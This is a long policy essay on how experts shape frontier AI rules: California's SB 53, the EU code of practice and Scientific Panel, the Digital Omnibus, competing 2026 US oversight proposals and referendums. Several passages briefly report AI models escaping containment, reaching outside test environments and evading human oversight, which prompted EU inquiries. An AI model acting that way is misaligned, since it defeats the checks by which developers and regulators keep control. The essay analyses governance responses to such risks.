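The major developers' positions on SB 53 do not show that they had changed their minds about regulation. If they had, those that fought SB 1047 would probably have supported SB 53, but Anthropic was the only major developer among its registered supporters, and it had already come to favour SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta were on neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents, although trade groups were still lobbying against the bill. The three companies' silence may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, but it could reflect how much SB 53 differed from SB 1047 rather than a change in their views. Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and wrote that the new rules would formalise what it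 and many competitors already did.

The last explanation is growing evidence of risk, which may have helped to justify having a law at all but can't explain why the law was so mild. Companies' reports had become more worrying, and Wiener's office quoted the working group on this. If the evidence had been decisive, the bill would probably have become stronger as the evidence accumulated, but it lost its audits and most of its penalties between July and September. Newsom had also accepted in his veto message that the risks were real.

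Newsom therefore signed SB 53 mainly because it was weaker than SB 1047, and the experts' report was probably the second most important reason. The report gave Wiener a model for a milder law and Newsom a reason to sign one without seeming to reverse himself. The two reasons are hard to separate because the report also helped weaken the bill. A clean test would be whether a governor would sign SB 53 without having commissioned a report, or SB 1047 after the experts had endorsed it.

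New York's RAISE Act is a rough comparison. It did not come from an expert group, but it ended up with duties similar to California's after negotiations that cut its highest penalties by 90%. This suggests that a state can reach such a compromise without commissioning experts first, though New York's governor could copy what California had just done.

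## What happens when experts draft the rules? The European Union's code for general-purpose AI

California's experts wrote a report that legislators were free to ignore. The European Union passed its law first. The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the EU then had 13 outside experts write a code of practice explaining how to meet them. The experts could not change the law, but most of the largest Western developers have promised to follow their interpretation of it.

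### Why the Act needed a code

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. But the Act does not specify which tests are good enough, who should run them, or when a risk is too high for release.

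Legislators had good reason to leave these questions open. They agreed on the text in December 2023, only a year after the release of ChatGPT, and methods for testing models were still changing quickly. The EU usually fills in such detail through technical standards, which take years to write. The Act therefore lets developers rely on a code until the standards are ready.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office mainly checks whether signatories are keeping to the code. Companies that do not sign must prove their compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, so they may still have to explain themselves in its terms. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

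Signing the code gives a company limited protection. Under EU product law, a company that follows an official standard usually gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Signatories to the code do not get this presumption, so the AI Office could still find that one of them had broken the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

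### Nine months of drafting

Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The AI Office had chosen the 13 experts to chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair for transparency.

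The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. After each one, participants sent written comments and discussed the text in working groups. The chairs then decided what to change, without a vote. According to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025), the final version was due on 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

The participants did not have equal access. Developers of general-purpose models had separate workshops with the chairs, because they would have to carry out the measures and knew most about the models. Most others depended on written comments and large online meetings. Private workshops can help the chairs learn that a proposed test is impractical, but they also let a company claim this with no critic present to question it. The deadlines also favoured large organisations. Participants had two weeks to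 comment on the first draft, which is much easier for a company with a legal team in Brussels than for a small charity.

One of the main disputes was over which systemic risks to list. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. The third draft made it optional for developers to consider discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. The change suited developers, who have better tests for hacking than for society-wide discrimination, and researchers who wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophes. Civil society groups objected, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was narrowing a law they had passed.

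The final text is a compromise. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they make the first judgement about whether their model poses any.

External evaluation was also contested. The Act mentions outside testing only as a possibility, but the chairs wanted independent experts to assess the riskiest models before release. Technology companies objected that this went beyond the law. AI safety groups supported it because they did not want developers to be the only judges of their own models. The final code keeps the requirement but exempts models that are as safe as one already assessed, and developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exemption could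 matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce. Even so, the requirement goes further than California's SB 53.

Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". This suggests that the revisions moved towards the industry's position, though the rule on outside evaluators shows that companies did not get everything they wanted.

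### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It therefore has to show that it meets those parts of the Act by other means.

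Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and the company complained of legal uncertainty and requirements that went beyond the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. In July 2026, Meta signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*.

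Some developers signed the code despite reservations about it or the Act. Google signed while warning that both could slow the development of AI in Europe. Mistral and the German developer Black Forest Labs signed too, although in July 2025 they had joined more than 40 other companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. The Commission refused, and its spokesman said, "There is no pause," according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). With the duties about to begin, even a developer that disliked the code had good reason to sign it rather than face more questions from the AI Office.

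### Was the process technocratic?

*Technosolutionism* is the habit of treating social problems as technical ones that better tools or procedures can solve. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, argue that the EU has adopted this habit from the companies it regulates. They compared the Act and the code with ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an EU expert group that included people from industry. For each text they recorded eight features, such as what future it describes, which risks it names and who is responsible for dealing with them.

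The 2019 guidelines warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning, and gave citizens and civil society a part in that reasoning. Under the general-purpose AI code, by contrast, a developer earns trust by writing reports, recording test results and naming a responsible executive. Oleart and Flores Moleón also object that the code ignores the workers who label training data and the environmental cost of AI. They conclude that technology companies have become co-authors of their own regulation.

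Their most serious point is about acceptable risk. Under the code, each developer defines the level of systemic risk at which it will still release a model. The developer is therefore the first to decide how great a chance of a mass-casualty attack people should have to live with, although this is not a technical question. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but neither the office nor the developer has to consult the public.

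Other parts of the critique are weaker. The code is narrower than the ethics guidelines partly because its purpose was to fill in specific articles of the Act. The Act also addresses the environment to some extent, by requiring developers to document the known or estimated energy use of their models. Reading the finished texts can show which assumptions they share with industry, but not who put them there. To show influence, researchers would have to match companies' comments on each draft with the changes in the next.

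Before the code was finished, Alrawi (2025) made a broader version of the charge in *Regulating AI without the people*, writing that ordinary citizens had little access to the consultations on the Act, while industry associations such as DigitalEurope helped shape the Act's wording. Alrawi's proposed remedies include citizens' assemblies and other local forums, with special efforts to reach migrants, rural residents and people on low incomes. However, the EU has already held citizens' panels on AI, and Oleart was among the researchers who dismissed them as "citizenwashing". More participation will probably not satisfy critics unless it can change the rules.

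The strongest argument for expert drafting is speed. For high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU relied on technical standards, which were so late that the EU had to postpone the rules. The code's chairs missed their deadline by ten weeks, but the rules for general-purpose models still took effect on time.

Both companies and civil society groups also wanted prompt guidance, according to 15 interviews and a workshop reported in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025). The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study, but the civil society participants were not simply repeating the industry's position, since they opposed weakening the Act.

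These are good reasons to let specialists write testing rules and to consult the people who must follow them, but not to give developers private workshops or let them set their own limits on risk.

### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The chairs' work ended with the code, but the AI Office still needed experts to help enforce the Act. In June 2025, the European Commission asked for candidates for a Scientific Panel (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and it appointed the 60 members a year later.

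Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national governments had to approve the panel's rules and used this power to demand membership quotas. Each member state would get at least one expert, and at least 80% of the members, or 48 people, would come from the EU and four associated countries, including Norway and Switzerland. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that small countries such as Malta and Cyprus could all supply a specialist in frontier AI. He wanted members with experience testing models independently of the companies that make them.

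The membership list published by the European Commission meets the quotas. All 27 member states have at least one expert, no country has more than three, and ten members come from outside the EU and its associates. The quotas may have excluded some stronger candidates, but the panel still includes well-known specialists in frontier AI, such as Bengio and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

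Panel members may not work for or contract with a provider of general-purpose models during their two-year terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Unlike the UN's AI panel, the Commission publishes members' declarations of interest. Conflicts of interest can also be non-financial. Four of the code's 13 drafters (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) now sit on the panel. They know what each measure was meant to achieve, but they may be slower than outsiders to conclude that one has failed.

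The panel's main formal power is the *qualified alert*. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. It must set out the facts and its reasons. After informing a board of national representatives, the Commission may use its enforcement powers, which as a last resort include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the EU market.

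According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if at least a third of the panel's members (20 people) agree. The AI Office may refuse the panel's request.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In late November the panel was still planning its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account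 of the second regular meeting mentions no qualified alert.

The requests may lead to a legal dispute, because some of the incidents happened during tests and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act would apply once a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Only a court can settle whether the Act covers such incidents, though the panel can explain what a model did.

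The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time, advises on wider issues such as standards and practical problems with the Act. Unlike the Scientific Panel, whose members serve as individuals, the forum gives organised interests a say. Its members come from academia, civil society and industry. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, according to The Brussels Times.

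The AI Office also buys expertise. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR, an American organisation that evaluates models, and other specialists to help spot signs that models are evading human oversight. But advice is of limited use without access to the models. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The AI Office had no power to demand access until August.

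### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, four months after refusing to pause the Act, the Commission proposed to delay part of it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would amend several others at once. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026, and it took effect in late July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| | Before the Omnibus | After |
|---|---|---|
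| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Companies must take steps to support it |
| Codes of practice | Commission could approve one by a formal legal act | Commission publishes an assessment of each code |
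| Duties for general-purpose models | From August 2025 | Unchanged |

The law also gave smaller companies some relief, banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and strengthened the AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now has sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect those companies' premises and recover its enforcement costs when it finds a breach.

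The change most relevant to frontier developers concerned codes of practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code to give it "general validity" across the EU, which it had never done for the general-purpose AI code. The stated reason in the new law is that codes have too little legal effect to need such approval. Refusing to sign the code therefore carries less risk for Meta than before, though Meta must still obey the Act.

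Did the Omnibus come from expert advice or from competitiveness politics? The regulation gives practical reasons for the delays: standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to its explanatory memorandum, the Commission's original proposal also aimed to strengthen competitiveness and lighten burdens on business. Hacker and colleagues connect that aim to the 2024 report on Europe's economy by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that industry and member states had both complained about the pace of implementation.

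Competitiveness politics probably explains why the EU reopened such a recent law, and the missing standards help explain which parts it delayed. The EU left the duties for general-purpose models alone even though companies had attacked them in their July 2025 letter, which suggests that lobbying did not decide everything. Developers already had a code to follow for those duties. But late standards cannot explain why the EU weakened the rule on staff training, a change the regulation justifies partly by the burden on smaller companies.

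Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that the Omnibus takes the EU's existing deference to technology companies further. They cite campaigners who called the wider package "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". That package also included a separate proposal on personal data, so the description fits the AI law less well, especially since the AI law gave the AI Office more powers.

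Outside experts contributed to the Omnibus. In November 2025, Hacker and colleagues recommended postponing the high-risk rules, and in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities gave an opinion on the proposal. But the Scientific Panel could have had little influence, because the Commission appointed it on 1 June 2026, only 15 days before Parliament approved the final text.

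## Should experts advise, or should they decide? The American proposals of 2026

The experts who drafted the EU's code worked under a law that a regulator could enforce. The United States has no federal law of that kind for frontier AI, so Americans spent much of 2026 arguing about whether experts should have any power over a model's release. The proposals range from a commission that would only write a report to an agency that could stop a model.

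A hypothetical case shows how the proposals differ. A week before a company plans to release a model, an evaluator finds that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards do not reliably prevent this. The company thinks the evaluator is exaggerating.

The government currently has no power designed for this situation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asks companies to let officials test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials could ask the company to wait, but it could refuse. They could also use a power meant for something else, as they did when they used export controls against Fable 5.

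Even the voluntary review was contentious. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted as few as 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told reporters that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government must be able to block dangerous systems (Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*). By contrast, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Engadget before seeing the final text that an opaque procedure could let an administration block a model for political reasons while claiming to act for security.

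The table compares the five main designs. "Open" marks a point that the proposal does not settle.

| | Who appoints the experts | Who pays | What they may see | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary commission | Open | Open | Open | Congress, by ignoring the report |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company | Each company | Open, so in practice what the company agrees to show | The company's managers and board |
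| Industry-funded standards body | Open | Mostly the industry | Models, up to 30 days before release | A federal overseer |
| Bank-style supervisor | The Senate confirms the leaders | Fees on the industry | Confidential information inside the company | The president can remove the leaders |
| Agency able to block models | Developers choose licensed evaluators, or an agency assigns them | Developers, a pooled fund or the government | Models, unredacted risk reports and answers to questions | The courts |

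### A temporary commission

The commission would have the least authority. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to President Biden's commerce secretary, proposes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) that Congress create the commission as a bipartisan body and give it six months to produce a first report. It would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, public interest groups, AI developers and independent experts.

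It would answer four questions. What should the federal government do itself? What should developers and the companies that deploy AI be responsible for, and how should the government enforce those responsibilities? How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks? And which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent?

None of this would help with the virus in the coming week. Baird therefore wants Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies without waiting for the commission. The commission's strength is that legislators would sit on it, and they might be more willing to act on a report they had helped to write than on one from outsiders.

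Baird's precedents are less encouraging than she suggests. After the Cold War, a commission rightly recommended turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened anyway. The 9/11 Commission's proposals became law, but only after the attacks. Baird also describes a private task force that the Markle Foundation, which she led, convened in 2002. Within six months it had set out how agencies should share intelligence, and some agencies began to follow its advice before the 9/11 Commission had finished. Experts may not need to wait for Congress if agencies are already looking for advice.

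### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
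- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which models reached outside their test environments.

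The Accord contained no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

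In the virus case, an auditor could warn the board committee, which could delay the release. But the four commitments do not require the committee to delay it, or the auditor to inform the government or the public. The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls work as intended, not whether the model is safe to release. A company could therefore detect the danger as planned, pass its audit and still release the model.

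The government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop their own standards. Each company therefore chooses its auditor and helps write the standards that the auditor may apply.

Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. He has also called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a hoax and warned that excessive restrictions could bankrupt American companies, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian-language report *Білий дім створив робочу групу для вивчення ризиків та можливостей ШІ*. Those views are compatible with the Accord, which deals with specific hazards such as hacking and leaves every decision to the companies.

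The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Supporters of a law can now propose duties that the six companies have already accepted in writing, though opponents can reply that the companies are doing these things anyway.

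### Hassabis's standards body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July, would give experts more power, but only in stages. Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

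The new body would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of tests, whereas the state laws use the number of computing operations. It would update its safety evaluations regularly, perhaps every three months. Developers would help design the evaluations at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making the model safer.

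At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the method had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body might coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

In the virus case, the body could warn the company during the first stage, but the company could release the model anyway. In the second stage, the model would fail, and the company would have to fix it before releasing it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the second stage should begin. This is a large gap because there is no settled way to measure these risks. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, that results are reported without their uncertainty, and that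 systems change after testing. A developer that did not want the second stage to begin could argue for years that the tests were not ready.

The board's composition is also unclear. TechCentral describes a board with a majority of independent technical experts, but in his essay Hassabis promises only that the board "includes" such experts, alongside representatives of open-source AI. If the independent experts were a minority, the companies and their allies might be able to outvote them on whether a model passes.

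A board majority from outside the industry would help, but it would not remove the industry's influence. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, yet critics still worry that public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues compare the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only money from outside the industry to define "safe" and "tested". Keeping industry money out of the definitions seems a better safeguard than a board majority, because even independent evaluators would have to apply a lenient definition.

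The White House reviewed a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop for a body modelled on FINRA. The SEC might oversee the body because, according to Fortune (2026), it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. But Congress wrote that authority for the securities business and would probably have to extend it before the body could keep an AI model off the market.

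### Supervision on the model of banks

Supervision is continuous, whereas an audit is an occasional check and a licence is usually a single decision made before a product goes on sale. Governments give supervisors the power to gather information and a good deal of discretion in using it, as Wills explains in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Bank examiners often work inside the banks they oversee and see records that a bank could not safely publish.

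Two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School want a similar system for the most advanced AI companies. The blog post *Experts Everywhere*, which attacks their proposal, quotes its main features. Industry fees could pay for the supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but the expert staff would be protected from day-to-day political pressure.

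In the virus case, a resident examiner would probably have seen early test results and pressed for better safeguards long before the final week. If the company still refused, a supervisor with a bank regulator's powers could order it to stop. Supervision could also cover risks that arise before release, as happened with the break-in at Hugging Face.

When examiners apply pressure privately, though, the public might never learn that an examiner had found the danger and accepted the company's explanation. Wills argues that supervisors often do their job well but concedes that they can hold real power with limited accountability. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* also advocates this approach but recognises that such supervision is prone to regulatory capture. Examiners depend on the company's staff for explanations and may later want jobs there.

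The best-known failures of supervision also come from banking. In the spring of 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, respectively the third, fourth and second largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). *Experts Everywhere* treats such failures as proof that confidence in examiners is misplaced. That goes too far, because three failures don't show how many others examiners prevented. But they do show that a company can fail even with examiners inside it. The stakes in AI also differ, because deposit insurance can repay a bank's customers, but nothing comparable can undo a pandemic.

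### The agency that Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have legal power from the start. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, he takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model. A qualified third party would have to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

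The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators could publish their criticisms as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. In high-stakes cases, an agency could assign highly rated evaluators to companies at random, which would stop a developer from picking a lenient one.

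The framework is weaker than its comparison with aviation suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but Anthropic does not propose that developers wait for such approval. Its agency would step in after identifying one of four violations: missing reports or evaluations, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. The last refers to models "as deployed", so, read literally, it might not apply to the virus case until the company had released the model.

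The draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress in the autumn is more precise about timing. CNA reports that evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that only a federal judge in Washington could then suspend the model, and that other agencies could not act on their own. If the evaluator finished a week before the release and used the full three days, the department and the judge would have four days to act before the release.

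Four days can be enough to get an emergency court order, but it is harder to show that the danger is "imminent". The evaluator has found that the model *could* help someone make a virus, but nobody has tried to use it for that yet, and the company would argue that the danger is remote. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model also requires imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the act but wants the government to have milder tools for earlier use, such as pressing a company to close a known gap in its safeguards. The virus case is a good argument for such tools.

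Amodei's proposal was likely to revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its own position, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted. The thresholds weaken this accusation because they exempt small rivals, but a large competitor trying to catch up would still have to pay for the same evaluations.

### Should unelected experts hold this power?

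*Experts Everywhere* states the democratic objection most plainly. It argues that experts are useful as witnesses whom other experts can contradict, and as advisers to officials, but should not make the government's decisions. The post cites *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ruling that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. But that ruling concerns who interprets a law, and does not stop Congress from giving an agency a clearly defined power.

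A better reason to object is that the final decision is only partly technical. Suppose the evaluator estimates that the model would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but also speed up medical research. A biologist may be the right person to make that estimate, but biologists have no special authority to decide whether faster research is worth the extra risk, because everyone would bear it.

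The usual reply is that legislators can set the experts' mandate and remove officials who misuse it. Congress can vote once on the rule that experts apply, even though it cannot study and vote on each model in a week. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal shows how tight such control could be. It would make developers submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release. The department could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would need Congress's approval to take effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

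This reply works only if the mandate is specific. Amodei would block "unacceptable risks", and the FRONTIER Act, as Fathom describes it, requires "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". If Congress adopts such phrases without defining them, experts will decide how much danger is acceptable. Anthropic's draft is clearer because it measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. But detailed rules become outdated, and if Congress must approve every change, a testing programme could fall years behind the models. Legislators could reasonably set the level of acceptable harm themselves and let experts update the tests.

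The power to remove officials is a cruder form of control, and it leaves the agency less insulated from politics. If the president can dismiss the agency's head, voters can hold someone responsible for its decisions. But a head who fears dismissal may clear a model from a company the president likes, or block one from a company he dislikes. Anthropic's framework is meant to limit this by holding equally capable models to the same standards and giving developers a fast appeal to the courts. It would also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, requiring a documented violation or an evaluator's finding instead.

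Publishing findings would also help, because voters and legislators cannot judge a decision they know nothing about. The evaluator could report that the model failed a biological test without publishing the instructions, but some findings would have to stay secret. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a major target for spies.

The democratic objection applies least to the Accord's auditors, who cannot give orders. But the Accord would let the company's executives and directors, whom the public did not elect and cannot remove, decide whether to release the virus-capable model. The objection therefore supports a clear law more than it supports voluntary arrangements.

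Voluntary arrangements also fail when a company has most to gain by refusing. Evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, usually under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Britain's AI Security Institute found in September how quickly such access can become uncertain. Hassabis expects companies to want the prestige of the "frontier" label, but prestige may matter little to a company whose rival is about to launch first. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued that comparable international standards bodies worked because ignoring them carried penalties, and that a standard without penalties is only a suggestion, TechCentral reports.

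Legal power also has limits. An American agency could keep a Chinese company's model off the American market, but could not force the company to submit it for testing before releasing it elsewhere. Once any developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and no authority can recall them, so an order to stop is useful only if it comes before the release.

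## What difference would a referendum make?

Voters, as well as Congress, could give experts power over frontier models. In 21 American states, including California, citizens can draft a law, collect signatures and put it to the voters. Swiss citizens can do the same with amendments to their constitution. As of early December 2026, there is no known vote of this kind on frontier AI regulation anywhere, so the best evidence of what effect one would have comes from another subject.

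### Referendums on Europe

Hutter first compared the 12 debates on European integration that ended in a national referendum with the other 75 he studied. On average, the referendum debates were more visible, involved more people outside the government and were more polarised. Whether a country held a referendum statistically accounts for more than 42% of the variation in visibility, but for no more than 27% of the variation in either of the other two measures. Civil society groups were also more prominent in the referendum debates, and parties were more divided internally.

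This comparison cannot show that referendums cause conflict. A government may call a referendum because the public is already fighting over a question, or because its own party cannot agree. Governments also tend to hold referendums on unusually important questions, such as whether to join the EU, and these questions would attract attention anyway.

Hutter's second comparison partly addresses this problem because it is made within each of the 12 debates, between the weeks around the vote and earlier stages.

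| | Average in earlier stages | Average in the campaign | Debates in which it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicisation index | 0.51 | 3.33 | 12 of 12 |
| Salience | 0.72 | 3.40 | 12 |
| Actor expansion | 0.51 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Polarisation | 0.19 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Civil society's share of statements | 0.13 | 0.28 | 11 |
| Radical parties' share of statements | 0.11 | 0.18 | 8 |
| Disagreement within parties | 0.26 | 0.44 | 9 |
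| Cultural arguments, as a share of all arguments | 0.36 | 0.33 | 4 |

The index rose more than sixfold, mostly because salience increased. The index multiplies salience by the sum of polarisation and actor expansion, so their averages give a rough idea of what each contributed. If only salience had risen, the index would have reached about 3.40 × (0.19 + 0.51) = 2.38. If only polarisation and actor expansion had risen, it would have reached about 0.72 × (0.26 + 0.73) = 0.71.

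Polarisation increased in only five campaigns: France and Switzerland in 1972, Austria in 1994, Sweden in 2003 and Britain in 2016. Radical parties became more visible in all five. In France's 2005 campaign on the European constitution, radical parties got less attention than before and polarisation did not rise. Much of the argument was within the Socialist Party, over whether the EU did enough to protect workers and welfare. Campaigns generally did not turn into arguments about national identity, although many scholars had expected them to.

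If existing conflict had simply led to the referendums, the debates should have been nearly as intense before the campaigns as during them. The increase during the campaigns is the strongest evidence against this explanation in the three French cases, because it was uncertain at the start whether France would hold a vote. But the last weeks before any major decision attract coverage, including when a parliament decides. A fairer test would compare the weeks before a referendum with the weeks before a parliamentary vote on a similar treaty. Hutter's data cover both, but he does not report that comparison, and he describes his results as associations.

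A vote on frontier AI would probably also raise the issue's salience and bring more participants into the debate, because the likely reasons for these effects have little to do with Europe. Parties have to take a public position, newspapers can plan coverage around a date, and a yes-or-no question gives each side a claim to be heard. Polarisation is harder to predict. Many European parties had long-held positions on integration, whereas American parties are still working out what they think about frontier models. A campaign could push them to opposite sides or divide each of them internally.

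The kind of vote matters too. Voters in Hutter's cases were mostly accepting or rejecting something governments had negotiated, whereas anyone can propose a California initiative, including a company it would regulate. The 12 cases are also a small part of the more than 60 referendums held on European integration, and none is more recent than 2016.

### California's withdrawn initiatives

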